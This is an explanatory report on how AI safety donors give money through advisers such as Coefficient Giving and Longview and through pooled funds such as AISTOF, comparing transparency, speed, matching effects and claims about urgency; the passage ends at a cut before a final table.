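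The writer Scott Alexander replied that he could name five organisations able to use an extra $10 million, apparently each, and that the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings in temporary grantmakers who move millions after a month or two of investigation. The post's author answered that some of these groups want money from other funders, some fall below Coefficient Giving's standard, and some are waiting for a grantmaker to look at them. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, estimated that the field had one grantmaker for every 28 people working in it, and doubted that this was too few. How quickly a donor can give depends largely on how carefully they want each grant checked. A donor happy to support well-known groups on reasonable evidence could give a large sum quickly, but one who wants to fund new organisations, or wants a full written investigation of each grant, will have to wait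 for an adviser with time.

### Other advisers

By May 2026, Coefficient Giving was advising dozens of outside AI safety funders. The other advisers do less AI safety work, or the scale of that work is harder to measure.

Founders Pledge starts working with donors earlier than Longview does. It asks entrepreneurs to promise part of what they will earn from selling their companies, and advises them once they have money to give. In 2024, its members gave $143 million to the organisations it recommended, 69% more than in 2023, and Founders Pledge (2025) counted 139 new members. These figures cover every cause and do not show how much went to AI safety. Founders Pledge has some expertise in AI safety, and *Updates on the effective giving ecosystem 2026* (Moore, 2026) describes it as the only charity evaluator that covers AI risks.

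The Effective Institutions Project advises donors and also runs its own projects. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz lists it twice in *The Big Nonprofits Post 2025* (thezvi, 2025), once for its main projects and once as a donation adviser. A donor might therefore want to ask whether it ever recommends its own work. Moore, who follows the field closely, includes it among the organisations for which he has no good sense of how much money they move.

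The Astralis Foundation is a pooled fund, so its donors don't have to compare research groups or read a report on each one. But they give up the final decision on grants, which clients of Longview's advisory service keep.

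## How pooled funds collect and grant money

A donor to a pooled fund decides how much to give, and the fund's managers choose the projects once the payment arrives. Suppose the Anthropic researcher has about $5 million in her donor-advised fund and recommends sending $1 million of it to a pooled fund. If the managers then back a group she dislikes, she can complain or stop giving, but she can't get the $1 million back.

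In return, a project may get its money sooner. When a donor takes advice, a research group has to wait for the adviser to investigate it, the donor to read the report and decide, and her account to send the payment. A pooled fund already holds the money and can pay as soon as its managers agree. The investigation may take just as long, though, since Longview Philanthropy describes the same two-stage process for grants from its funds as for grants it recommends to clients.

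Fund managers may also find projects that a donor would miss. EA Funds, which runs several pooled funds open to anyone, argued in 2026 that people who have read thousands of applications hear about small projects early. A donor working alone tends to fund the projects that are easiest to find, which often need her money least. But EA Funds conceded that some well-connected donors may do better than a fund. The Anthropic researcher might do better when funding technical work close to her own, but probably not when funding a small policy group in Brussels.

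A pooled fund makes grants under its own name instead of the donor's, which matters most in policy work. In October 2025, Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving) wrote that right-of-centre groups benefit from recognisably right-of-centre funders, and that groups working on European policy benefit from European ones. This was its reason for mostly advising other donors on their own giving instead of pooling their money. It still offered to connect donors who wanted something simpler with Longview's funds and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF).

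### Longview's Frontier AI Fund

Longview launched its private Frontier AI Fund in the last quarter of 2024, for people giving more than $100,000 a year. The fund had raised $8.6 million by 11 April 2025, according to *Longview is now offering AI grant recommendations to donors giving >$100k / year* (Sim, zdgroff and colleagues, 2025).

According to a mid-2026 copy of Longview Philanthropy's *Frontier AI Fund*, the fund raised $20 million in its first nine months, from December 2024 to September 2025, and paid $11.1 million to 18 organisations. That is 55% of the money raised, and an average of about $617,000 per organisation. The recipients worked on research, engineering, communications, advocacy and bringing new people into the field.

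More than half of the $20 million arrived after 11 April, so the 45% still in the bank doesn't show that the fund was slow. By September the fund had paid out $2.5 million more than it had raised by April, so at least that much went from donors to working organisations in under six months. A fund that wants to pay for urgent projects also has to keep some money ready. One that grants everything once a year, at a fixed deadline, could report a higher conversion figure but might be too late to help a group that needs an answer next week.

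The 55% figure is a little uncertain. Longterm Wiki's page *Longview Philanthropy*, last updated in January 2026, lists the same $11.1 million and 18 organisations but only $13 million raised, which would make the share 85%. It cites Longview's own page, so the wiki may have the number wrong, or Longview may have revised its page since.

By the end of August 2026, Longview Philanthropy had removed both dollar amounts from the page. It still offered only the "inaugural" report to prospective donors, and only to those looking to give over $100,000. Someone considering a first gift that autumn would have had results almost a year old, unless Longview shared something newer privately. Existing donors may know more, because contributors receive reports every six months, according to Longterm Wiki.

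Longview says in *Join 2000 people donating through the ECF* that keeping the reports private lets it use the fund for riskier, more ambitious or confidential projects. This is a reasonable argument for some grants, since a group that looks for security holes at AI companies might not want those companies to read about its plans. But outsiders can't judge whether the 18 organisations were good choices, or whether another funder would have funded them anyway. Zach Stein-Perlman endorsed the fund in a comment on Longview's post because he expected it to make valuable AI safety grants, but he didn't claim to have reviewed the grants.

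The fund's $11.1 million was less than a fifth of the $60 million or more that Longview directed in 2025, so most of Longview's money still seems to come from donors who approve their own grants.

### The public fund that Longview closed

Anyone could give to Longview's Emerging Challenges Fund. The fund received $1.5 million from 2,171 people in 2025, an average of about $690 each. Roughly 145 donors giving that amount would match one person giving $100,000 to the Frontier AI Fund.

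The public fund had to be able to explain its grants to all its donors. Longview required each recipient to have a public case for its work that would appeal to many kinds of donor. It also considered whether the group would benefit from having many funders. Support from 2,000 ordinary people can help some groups' reputations by showing that they don't depend on one rich donor or on the AI industry.

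The fund's grants were easy to check. Longview Philanthropy's *2024 Report* lists that year's new grants, which come to about $1.3 million:

- $733,000 to six European civil society organisations, as emergency support for work on the EU's AI Act
- $210,000 to the Council on Strategic Risks, to promote non-nuclear deterrence
- $150,000 to the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which places technical experts in government
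- $150,000 to the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, for advice on biosecurity and AI policy
- $50,000 to Pacific Forum, for unofficial talks between the United States and China

A donor who cared only about AI therefore also paid for work on nuclear weapons. In 2025 the fund made six grants, including some to groups that test what AI systems can do and whether they could help someone misuse biology.

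Townsend (2023), in *Evaluation report*, assessed Longview's fund for Giving What We Can, the organisation behind the 10% pledge. He found the process for choosing such grants sound and Longview's network of experts surprisingly large. But he saw only one case in which Longview had investigated a grant thoroughly and then rejected it, so he could say little about how it rejects projects.

Townsend also noted that the fund often paid for projects that someone else, such as one of Longview's wealthy clients, would otherwise have funded. He therefore examined all of Longview's grantmaking, not only the public fund.

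He acknowledged other weaknesses in his evaluation. Giving What We Can had started the fund in 2022, asked Longview to choose the grants, and written the fund's publicity. It could also spend only about ten researcher-days on each organisation it evaluated. Giving What We Can still decided to recommend the fund, and to split the budget of its own Risks and Resilience Fund equally between that fund and the Long-Term Future Fund.

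Both of those funds had stopped taking donations by October 2026. Longview Philanthropy said its *Emerging Challenges Fund* would make a final round of grants from gifts received by 30 September and publish a last report later in the year. Since August 2022 the fund had granted more than $3.5 million, about a third of what the Frontier AI Fund paid out in its first nine months. Longview said that a public fund covering several causes takes sustained time and attention, and that Longview is better placed to advise major donors. It pointed small donors to the Risks and Resilience Fund, but said it had not evaluated that fund in depth.

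### A fund for digital sentience

Unlike the Frontier AI Fund, which holds money until its managers find a good project, Longview's Digital Sentience Fund started with projects that needed money. In 2025, Longview, the Swiss grantmaker Macroscopic and the Navigation Fund invited proposals on whether AI systems could be conscious or have feelings (Longview Philanthropy, *Consortium for Digital Sentience Research and Applied Work*). When the call closed, about $2.5 million of vetted proposals had no funding, and Longview is asking donors to help pay for them (Longview Philanthropy, *Digital Sentience Fund*). Longview will describe the recipients and the open projects to anyone who asks, so donors can find out roughly what their money will fund.

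Zach Freitas-Groff, who manages the fund, has given a rough breakdown of its recent grants together with gifts that Longview advised on. About half went to bringing people into the field and 40% to research. A little over 10% went to work with AI companies, and another 10% to other things such as communications. (The figures add up to more than 100%, so they are only approximate.)

Stein-Perlman did not endorse this fund, though he held the view weakly. He thinks the long-term future should guide the work, but he expected most of the recruits to study whether today's AI models are conscious or how to treat them better now. Freitas-Groff replied that he shares the long-term goal, but a funder can't steer recruits very precisely. It can recruit lawyers instead of machine-learning researchers and suggest topics, but they then choose their own work. Derek Shiller, another commenter, argued that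 the field would earn influence over later political decisions by doing good research on near-future AI systems.

A donor who agreed with Stein-Perlman could tell an adviser to recommend only work on the long-term questions. If she gave to the fund, half her money would probably go to the recruitment he objects to.

### AISTOF

JueYan Zhang worked as a hedge fund manager for ten years so that he could give away much of what he earned. According to Schmidt Sciences' *JueYan Zhang*, his AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund began in September 2023. The fund tries to make AI disasters less likely and less severe by supporting governance work, technical research and tests of AI models. Its distinctive aim is to act quickly when an opportunity comes up.

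In early December 2026, the Manifund profile of the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund (AISTOF) listed more than $30 million raised and more than 150 grants committed. If AISTOF had committed about $30 million, the average grant would be roughly $200,000. Manifund had handled $4.6 million for 46 AISTOF projects since 2024, or about $100,000 each, so the grants paid in other ways are probably larger on average.

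It isn't clear how much AISTOF has paid out. An older, undated profile from Schmidt Sciences lists over $10 million raised and over $7 million paid out. The newer profile reports commitments rather than payments, and a fund may pay a committed grant over several years.

The profile's $30 million total is also hard to reconcile with the forecast in Manifund's funder bulletin that AISTOF will give $40 million in 2026 alone. The profile is probably out of date, since the $30 million total was already being cited in July, but AISTOF would have had to give a great deal in the second half of the year to reach $40 million.

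Zhang has used a personal Manifund account, *@JueYan*, to make small, urgent gifts that a large foundation would struggle to make. One donation of $13,000 let an American PhD student move to Britain for a temporary job at the government department responsible for AI. Another, of $3,000, helped pay the visa fee for an American researcher joining the UK AI Security Institute. Either person might have lost the position if the money had taken three months to arrive.

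AISTOF also appears to support much larger programmes. Granted AI, a website that lists grant opportunities, names it as a backer of the Alignment Project, which UK AISI runs with a group of governments, companies and charities. UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives the project's total funding as £27 million, but AISTOF's share isn't public. AISTOF's money goes through a second group of decision-makers at the project before it reaches a researcher. Donations to the Risks and Resilience Fund similarly went through a second group when that fund gave to the Emerging Challenges Fund.

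The best outside evidence for AISTOF's judgement is that Open Philanthropy, a much larger funder, was glad AISTOF had backed technical safety research before Open Philanthropy expanded its own grants in 2025. When AISTOF started, Open Philanthropy had only one grantmaker working mainly on technical safety, so even a small fund could make a real difference in the field. The praise concerns AISTOF's choice of field and isn't evidence that Zhang answers applicants quickly.

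### The funds compared

The table also includes EA Funds' Transformative AI Fund, the successor to the Long-Term Future Fund. It is the closest remaining alternative for small donors who want public reports and care mainly about AI. All amounts are in US dollars.

| Fund | Minimum gift | Who chooses grants | What the public can see | Money in | Money out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Fund | For donors giving over $100,000 | Longview's grantmakers | A general description; the report goes to large donors | $20M by September 2025 | $11.1M by September 2025 |
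| Digital Sentience Fund | For donors giving over $100,000 | Longview, with Freitas-Groff as manager | Types of grant; details on request | Not published | Not published |
| Emerging Challenges Fund (closing) | None | Four Longview managers | Annual reports on its grants | $1.5M in 2025 | Over $3.5M since August 2022 |
| AISTOF | None published | Zhang | Totals, and projects paid through Manifund | Over $30M since September 2023 | Over 150 grants committed; total paid not published |
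| Transformative AI Fund | None | A small EA Funds team | A grants database; quarterly reports planned | About $1M to start | First report due by the end of 2026 |

The two funds that accept small gifts publish the most about their grants, and the large private funds publish the least. Small donors can't ask a manager for a private briefing, so they often have to rely on public reports. The Transformative AI Fund will leave a grant out of its public database if it and the recipient agree that the work needs privacy, but will still count the money in its totals. Longview could similarly publish yearly totals for the Frontier AI Fund without naming confidential projects.

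### How fast the funds decide

Most of these funds advertise how fast they decide on grants. That is separate from how fast donors give their money away. A donor could leave money in a charitable account for ten years and then give it to a fund that decides on grants in three days.

| Fund | What it offers on speed | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier AI Fund | Can fund urgent opportunities | At least $2.5M raised and paid out within six months |
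| Digital Sentience Fund | No stated decision time | Calls for proposals with fixed deadlines |
| Emerging Challenges Fund | Could act "within days" on urgent projects | Emergency grants in 2024, but no decision times |
| AISTOF | "Structured to be fast" | A recommendation from Manifund's head |
| Transformative AI Fund | Quick replies, with no number yet | Figures promised in a later report |

The Emerging Challenges Fund made the most specific claim about quick decisions. The emergency grants to European groups are the most likely example, but we can't tell from the word "emergency" how long the groups waited. The fund made only six grants in 2025, so it can't have made quick decisions very often.

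In *find funding fast*, a 2026 post, the head of Manifund wrote that some AI safety funders take months to decide while others confirm in days. He recommended AISTOF for its speed but gave no decision times for it. Manifund has handled 46 of AISTOF's projects, so he is well placed to judge its speed, though he also has some reason to be kind to a partner.

The claim is believable because one person runs AISTOF and doesn't need to call a meeting. Longview requires at least two members of its team to consider a grant exceptional. The second opinion takes time but may catch a bad grant, so a donor's choice between the funds may depend on whether she values speed or the extra check more.

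Grantmaking in the Digital Sentience Fund's field is slower. Longview Philanthropy's 2026 *Request for Proposals* for work on digital minds closed on 24 July. A philosopher who had an idea in August would have to approach Longview directly or wait for another call. But deadlines let grantmakers compare many proposals at once, and most academic research can probably wait a few months.

When EA Funds launched the Transformative AI Fund, it argued that new projects often need a quick funding decision. Someone who hears nothing for months may take a secure job or start a PhD, and the project never begins. A first grant of $25,000 can decide whether a pilot happens, but EA Funds says large funders can rarely assess such small requests or reply within weeks. The Long-Term Future Fund specialised in small grants, with more than 820 since 2017, averaging about $42,000. The Transformative AI Fund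 expects most of its grants to be below $150,000.

The managers of the Transformative AI Fund declined to promise a response time until they were confident they could meet it, and warned that decisions would be slower in the first few months. They plan to report on their progress before the end of 2026, and asked donors to judge them by their reports rather than by the launch announcement.

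## How Open Philanthropy opened to outside donors

Open Philanthropy spent most of its first decade helping one couple, Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, give away their fortune, though it had always hoped to advise other people as well. It began doing so on a large scale in 2024, starting with lead poisoning, and later treated AI safety as a special case.

### Early advice in other causes

In 2018 Open Philanthropy was recommending fewer grants than Tuna and Moskovitz wanted to fund, so it had little to offer other donors. It also wanted to improve its methods before promoting them. In *Update on Partnerships with External Donors*, its co-founder Holden Karnofsky (2018) expected it to look for more donors once it had more good grants than the couple could pay for.

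Chloe Cockburn, who led Open Philanthropy's work on criminal justice reform, knew of far more good grants than her budget covered, so she advised other donors too. Karnofsky estimated that donors had given, on her advice, a sum equal to more than 25% of what she managed for Open Philanthropy. For Lewis Bollard, who led the work on farm animals, the figure was about 10%. Karnofsky gave no figure for AI risk, which he considered a less developed field.

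Cockburn's donors mostly wanted her own recommendations, or a fund she would oversee, and were less interested in Open Philanthropy's full process. One group visited the office for a year to learn about all its causes, then chose criminal justice, partly because a narrower focus would let them see the effects of their gifts more clearly. Open Philanthropy did not put these outside grants through its usual process or list them on its website, so the public could not easily count them.

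### The fund against lead poisoning

The Lead Exposure Action Fund, launched in 2024, became the model for funding a cause jointly with other donors. Open Philanthropy chose lead because it causes around a million deaths a year, yet philanthropists were spending only $10 million to $15 million a year on it. There was also good evidence that governments could reduce exposure cheaply. After Bangladesh acted against lead in turmeric, a study found that blood lead levels had fallen by about 30%.

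A donor who had worked with Open Philanthropy before was already looking into environmental toxins, and independently chose lead and suggested a pooled fund. Twelve partners eventually committed more than $125 million, according to Coefficient Giving (2025), at least eight times what philanthropists had been spending on the problem each year.

One of the donors was Anna McKelvey, who gives with her husband Jim, a co-founder of the payment company Square. In The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Cari Tuna on Why Her Organization Will Offer Free Advice* (2025), she said that joining shared funds spares the couple from competing for staff or repeating other people's work.

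Lead exposure suits a pooled fund well because researchers can measure the lead in a child's blood, and the result doesn't depend on who paid for the programme. Open Philanthropy used the same structure in 2025 for the $120 million Abundance & Growth Fund, which supports economic growth and scientific progress. The two funds' totals may include some of Good Ventures' own money, so their sum may overstate what outsiders gave.

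### A new name and a new structure

Open Philanthropy directed more than $100 million from donors other than Good Ventures in 2024. It had more than doubled that amount by 18 November 2025, the day it became Coefficient Giving. The total for 2025 was over $200 million, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026), and the team that works with donors grew from two people to ten.

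The old name had become a problem because many outsiders thought Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures were the same thing. They had some reason to think so, because the organisation had worked for most of its history "primarily as outsourced staff for Good Ventures", according to Coefficient Giving's *The Story Behind Our New Name* (2025).

The bigger change for donors was that each programme became a fund. Programmes had been internal teams that advised mainly Good Ventures on grants. Other donors can now give to a fund, and the same team chooses the grants. Each fund's page lists some of its grants and the contributors who agree to be named.

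Coefficient Giving also offers donors a "menu" of grants, lessons on a cause, and help with setting up accounts and checking charities. The advice is free. Coefficient Giving invited people giving over $250,000 a year to get in touch, though chief executive Alexander Berger told the Associated Press that there was no firm minimum.

In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, Tuna attributed the timing to staff capacity. The staff had spent years building enough capacity to give away her and Moskovitz's money, and could take on other donors as the couple neared the pace needed to spend down their fortune. This differs slightly from Karnofsky's plan to seek other donors when the couple's money ran short. In March 2026 Berger wrote that there were still more good grants than money across the organisation's causes, but also that Good Ventures was eager to give faster.

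### How much of the outside money went to AI safety

There is no public figure for how much of this outside money went to AI safety, but the evidence suggests it was a small part of the total.

In November 2025, The Chronicle of Philanthropy carried an Associated Press report that outside donors had given more than $300 million over two years, mostly to global health. Four months later, Coefficient Giving told Transformer that it had raised more than $300 million from other donors for global health and wellbeing "in the last few years". The second category is broader, since Open Philanthropy's website had also used it for economic growth and farm animal welfare.

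The yearly totals, over $100 million for 2024 and over $200 million for 2025, also add up to just over $300 million. If all these figures describe the same money, almost none of it went to AI. But each figure is a minimum, and "the last few years" may include years before 2024. The yearly totals also may not include every gift that donors made directly to AI safety groups after taking advice.

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy was advising more than 20 individual AI safety donors, which gives another rough idea of the scale. If 20 donors each gave $250,000 a year on its advice, the total would be $5 million a year. If each gave ten times as much, it would be $50 million, about a seventh of the $351 million that Coefficient Giving reported for its own technical safety, security and fieldbuilding grants in 2025. Either total could be far too low if even one of the donors is very rich.

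Outsiders can't settle the question by adding up public grants, as Manifund did, because they don't know the total of the non-public ones. Some of the $200 million "directed" for 2025 may also not have reached a working organisation yet, since Forbes India described it as money that donors had committed.

### Why AI donors mostly got advice

Open Philanthropy set out its approach to AI donors in *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders*, published in October 2025. Berger wrote it with Liz Givens, the director of partnerships, according to an Open Philanthropy newsletter (2025). They argued that a policy group's donors affect its influence, so AI donors should usually give under their own names.

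Suppose a conservative think tank in Washington wants Congress to require safety tests for AI models. If its largest donor is a Republican investor, a Republican senator's staff may see the proposal as coming from their own side. If the same money comes from a San Francisco fund that also pays for progressive groups, the staff may suspect that one rich donor is behind the campaign. The think tank can hire just as many people with the fund's money, but it may persuade fewer senators.

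This matters to Open Philanthropy because it wants support from both parties. In *Our Approach to AI Safety and Security*, Berger and Emily Oehlsen, the organisation's president, called it a mistake to make safety a partisan issue and noted that many AI safety efforts now face well-funded opponents.

Open Philanthropy therefore offered each donor a quarterly or yearly list of grants based on what the donor wanted to fund. It also offered to find other funders to share the cost of a grant. The investor in the example could use Open Philanthropy's research and still send the money himself.

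The argument is weaker for technical research. A new method for detecting deception in an AI model works equally well whoever pays for it. A research group may still want several donors, because it could lose most of its staff if its only large donor stopped giving.

Less than seven weeks after the October post, the AI programme also became a fund, called Navigating Transformative AI. Donors can now give money to Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers and let them choose the grants, as donors to the lead fund do. This could suit an Anthropic employee with $1 million to give and little free time, especially one who wants to support technical research.

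The new fund is less useful to a policy group that needs visibly independent donors. Coefficient Giving kept its menus of grants for people who want to make their own decisions and for fields that especially need a wider range of funders, and AI policy is clearly one of them. Its advisory work has also kept growing. It advertised for a managing director of philanthropic advisory in April 2026, and by May it was advising dozens of outside AI safety funders.

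### How an outside gift can bring in Good Ventures' money

When a group limits the share of its budget that can come from Good Ventures, a gift from another donor can let Good Ventures give more. Open Philanthropy calls this an implicit match because nobody has promised the extra money.

The size of the match depends on the maximum share *s* of its budget that the group lets Good Ventures fund. Other donors must supply the remaining 1 − *s*, so each dollar they give allows Good Ventures to give *s*/(1 − *s*) dollars.

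| Good Ventures' maximum share | What $1 from another donor unlocks | Total added to the budget |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | $0.50 | $1.50 |
| 40% | $0.67 | $1.67 |
| 50% | $1.00 | $2.00 |
| 60% | $1.50 | $2.50 |

Open Philanthropy estimated that it would match each outside dollar with about one dollar of its own. That is correct if a group caps the share of its money from any one source at half. But Open Philanthropy also wrote that these groups want only a minority of their money to come from one source, and with a cap below half, the match is less than a dollar.

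For example, a research group might want to spend $4 million next year but take no more than half of its funding from Good Ventures. If other donors have promised $1.5 million, Good Ventures can give only $1.5 million, which leaves the group $1 million short. If a new donor then gives $500,000, Good Ventures adds another $500,000, and the group can carry out its whole plan.

If a second donor then offers $500,000, her gift won't lead Good Ventures to give more unless the group has a use for more than $4 million. There would also be no match if Good Ventures had never wanted to give more than $1 million, because it would already have been below the cap. The formula applies only while the cap limits how much Good Ventures gives.

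Good Ventures can afford to give more. Forbes India's *Change agents* reported that Tuna and Moskovitz want to give away most of their fortune as quickly as they can, but that it keeps growing. Staff time is a tighter limit than money. Coefficient Giving more than tripled its technical AI safety grants, from $46 million in 2024 to $157 million in 2025, but Berger warned that its AI giving might not increase dramatically in 2026. He wanted grantmakers to spend some of their limited time helping to create new organisations, which takes far more work per dollar at first.

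The match is most likely at groups that Coefficient Giving already knows well, because increasing their grants takes relatively little work. A donor can ask the group what its cap is and whether Good Ventures has reached it. Open Philanthropy also occasionally offered formal one-for-one matches, which are more predictable.

A gift through the new AI fund may not produce a match. Coefficient Giving would choose the grant, and Good Ventures is its main source of money, so a group worried about its independence might count the gift towards the same cap. A donor who wants a match is probably better off giving to the group directly.

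### Are outside gifts really 2 to 5 times as effective?

In October 2025 Open Philanthropy told potential donors that it could typically recommend grants 2 to 5 times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal AI safety funding, meaning the grants Good Ventures would drop first if it had less money. At 3 times, a $1 million gift would do as much good as another $3 million spent on such marginal grants.

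Open Philanthropy gave four reasons for the claim but published no calculation, and a precise one would be hard to produce. Coefficient Giving wrote in its essay on the new name that formal estimates for individual grants are less useful for goals such as preventing a rare catastrophe, so it relies more on ranking grants and comparing them by judgement. The range is probably a summary of staff members' opinions, and it appeared in a post meant to attract donors.

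One of the four reasons was that AI safety as a whole has too little money. Open Philanthropy estimated that philanthropists spent about 20 times as much on climate change. But a shortage would make Good Ventures' grants more valuable too. It is a reason to donate, but it doesn't explain why an outsider's dollar would do more good than one from Good Ventures.

Another reason was that new donors could correct Open Philanthropy's blind spots. This is a good argument for having independent donors, but Open Philanthropy can't recommend grants whose value it doesn't see, so donors who want to fund what it misses have to look elsewhere.

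The other two reasons could make an outsider's dollar worth more. Good Ventures chooses not to fund some groups that Open Philanthropy thinks are excellent, such as certain conservative groups working on AI policy. A donor willing to support them can choose from very good grants that Good Ventures has not funded. Benjamin Todd guessed that such groups faced a funding bar 1.5 to 3 times higher. His estimate gives this argument some outside support and overlaps with the lower half of Open Philanthropy's range.

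The remaining reason is that many groups need a wider range of donors, and this is where the match comes in. It adds less than it seems to, because Good Ventures could have spent its matching dollar on something else. Count the good done by Good Ventures' marginal dollar as 1, and suppose a dollar given to the new group does *v*. If a donor's dollar unlocks *m* dollars, the total gain is:

*v* + *m*(*v* − 1)

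If the group is only as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants, *v* is 1 and the match adds nothing. Good Ventures has just moved a dollar between two equally good uses. If the group is 1.5 times as good and the match is one for one, the gain is 1.5 + 0.5, or 2. To reach 5 with the same match, the group has to be 3 times as good. (If Good Ventures would otherwise have left the money in the bank for years, the match may be worth more.)

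The two advantages can't both apply to a single grant. If Good Ventures refuses to fund a conservative think tank, a gift to it can't draw matching money from Good Ventures. Without that match, the think tank itself would have to be 2 to 5 times as good as Good Ventures' marginal grants. A multiple of about 2 is easy to believe for some grants, but 5 is a strong claim to make without showing the estimates behind it.

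The range could also change quickly, so an estimate from October 2025 may not hold for a donor in 2027. The first outside donors can fund the best neglected groups, and later donors have to choose from what is left, which lowers the multiple. But if Good Ventures also gives more, its own marginal grants will probably become less effective, which raises the multiple.

### Outside donors in 2026

Coefficient Giving directed at least $1 billion in 2025, the latest full year with a figure for outside donors. About a fifth of that, at least $200 million, came from them. In 2026 Tuna told Stanford PACS that more donors "are joining all the time", but she didn't say how many or how much they were giving to AI safety.

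Coefficient Giving as a whole is growing quickly. By September 2026 it was on track to give away $2 billion that year, according to *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026). This growth doesn't show that outside donors doubled their gifts, because a single $825 million increase could account for most of it. In partnership with Good Ventures, Coefficient Giving had raised its 2026 commitment to GiveWell, which recommends global health charities, from $175 million to $1 billion.

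Subtracting Tuna and Moskovitz's giving from Coefficient Giving's total is also an unreliable way to estimate what other donors gave, because the published figures have different dates and are both minimums. The Associated Press article on WFTV's website put Coefficient Giving's total since 2014 at more than $8 billion in November 2026, while Stanford PACS credited Tuna and Moskovitz with more than $5 billion earlier in the year. Smith wrote in September that the couple's fortune had supplied most of the $7 billion given away by then.

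Berger said in July that Coefficient Giving might grow a lot, partly because it wanted to spend faster, but that he didn't expect it to dominate the new giving. He was even less sure how much money Anthropic's staff would bring, and told Smith that Coefficient Giving had "basically no idea" what to expect because each donor will make their own decisions.

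## Whether advisers urge fast giving because of short timelines

Advisers mostly don't publicly cite the nearness of powerful AI as a reason for donors to hurry. When Coefficient Giving has urged outside donors to give sooner, its main reason has been that far more charitable money is coming, so a dollar probably does more good now than later. It also cites short timelines, but mostly to explain the speed of its own AI grants. Longview Philanthropy and the pooled fund AISTOF have published very little about how fast a donor should give.

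A donor's reason for giving quickly determines when she should change her plans. A donor who gives quickly because AI may transform the world by 2029 should slow down if AI progress stalls. One who does so because Anthropic's staff are about to donate billions should slow down if the company's shares crash. If a policy group needs $200,000 before a vote next month, a donor should decide this month, whatever she thinks about AI or the stock market.

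### What Berger meant by "these trends"

On 9 July 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, said his organisation wanted to "spend faster in response to these trends". The Associated Press quoted the remark in November. Out of context, "these trends" could easily refer to the pace of AI progress.

The full conversation, in Asterisk's *What should we do about all this AI money?*, suggests that Berger meant money. He and Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, were discussing an essay by Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe, who had estimated how much philanthropy the new AI fortunes could pay for. Berger made the remark when asked how far the new donors would rely on existing organisations such as his own.

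Later in the conversation he said that donors with cash available should probably spend faster, because they can help bridge the period before much more funding arrives. The best funding gaps may be harder to find once it does. He also wanted to build organisations that could use larger sums later. He didn't give short timelines as a reason.

Reich came closer to doing so. If AI brings material abundance within 10 or 20 years, he argued, fewer causes will need charity afterwards, so donors who believe the AI companies' forecasts ought to spend quickly. But Reich is a critic of big philanthropy and doesn't advise donors for a living. (Coefficient Giving funds Asterisk, which says it keeps full control of what it publishes.)

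Two weeks after the event, Coefficient Giving's *Increasing Our 2026 Allocation to GiveWell’s Recommendations to $1 Billion* (2026) ranked the reasons for the increase. The first is the expectation of more money from both Good Ventures and other donors. Rapid AI progress is "a secondary factor", and Good Ventures' long-standing wish to spend faster comes third.

The main reason to give sooner has two parts. First, Coefficient Giving's models generally suggest that global health funders do the most good by spreading money evenly over time, so that the best opportunities get funded every year. If more money will be available in the coming years, it makes sense to spend some of it earlier, when there is less. Second, charities need time to grow. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households by phone, secured investments in 2026 to build a supply chain for many more phones, according to WFTV.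 It did this before the new money arrived because it couldn't send cash to many of the people who need it without more phones.

All of this concerns global health, where the argument for giving quickly because of short timelines differs from the one in AI safety. Coefficient Giving thinks that transformative AI, if it goes well, could make the world so much richer that it needs less aid. Money saved for later would then do less good. In AI safety, the worry is that AI may go badly, and that research finished after dangerous systems arrive will be too late to help. A donor could accept one of these arguments and reject the other.

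### Coefficient Giving on its own AI grants

In his annual letter of March 2026, Berger wrote that people who expected powerful AI soon had made much better predictions than he had, and that Coefficient Giving was looking for changes that would let it act with greater urgency. Claire Zabel, one of its senior staff, was building a team to prepare for the possibility of short timelines.

But the letter also made a case for patience. In 2019 Open Philanthropy gave $250,000 to a student side project that later became MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers. Its first cohort had five fellows, and it now takes around 100 scholars at a time. MATS says that more than 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security. Berger wanted to start more organisations that could grow like this, even if AI giving rose less in 2026. He hoped some would become much larger in 2027 and 2028.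 Someone sure that transformative AI would arrive in 2028 would be unlikely to plan this way, so Berger was probably treating short timelines as one possibility among several.

By September, the head of AI and biosecurity grantmaking at Coefficient Giving was using stronger language, writing that "transformative AI may arrive soon, and the world isn't ready for it". This is the clearest statement about short timelines from any of the advisers, and it explains why Coefficient Giving was giving more and deciding faster. The same week, Coefficient Giving's *We’re Scaling Our Global Health & Wellbeing Giving* (2026) also promised faster spending, but tied it to the billions in new philanthropic money that might soon become available.

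Open Philanthropy's October 2025 appeal to new AI safety donors comes closest to telling outsiders to hurry because of AI progress. It described a "narrow window of opportunity" just after a passage on growing dangers. The appeal cited a survey in which experts and skilled forecasters estimated that AI matching top virologists on certain tests would make a human-caused epidemic five times as likely in a given year by 2028. AI models reached some of those abilities within months. But the appeal's four reasons to donate concerned neglected groups, the need for varied donors, blind spots and a general shortage of funds, all of which a donor who expects transformative AI in 2045 could accept.

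### What the other advisers have said

Longview Philanthropy has given donors several reasons to give but has said little about when to do it. In April 2025, when it opened its service to people giving over $100,000 a year, it argued that gaps left by the largest donors could make an extra gift several times more valuable than one from an existing donor. The announcement doesn't mention timelines or recommend a yearly rate of giving. On an undated page about grantmaking, Longview says it expects AI to outperform humans at nearly all tasks in "the coming decades", which is not a short timeline, though the sentence may be old.

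Longview Philanthropy writes about urgency only in relation to particular grants. In a report on its public fund for 2024, it says it made some grants "quickly to fill an urgent need". Longview also helped some donors give sooner in 2025, so its staff may make a stronger case for speed in private.

AISTOF advertises on its Manifund profile that it is built to catch new opportunities quickly. This refers to how fast the fund makes grants, and the profile includes no advice on how fast donors should give.

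EA Funds launched its Transformative AI Fund in August 2026 because it was betting that a great deal of philanthropic money would soon arrive, and feared that the field lacked organisations able to use it. The fund's page, *Transformative AI Fund*, adds that early funding can matter a lot because most new organisations start with small cheques. This argument also promotes the fund, which writes small cheques, but it fits what happened with MATS.

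The table gives the wording of the main statements and whose pace each one concerns.

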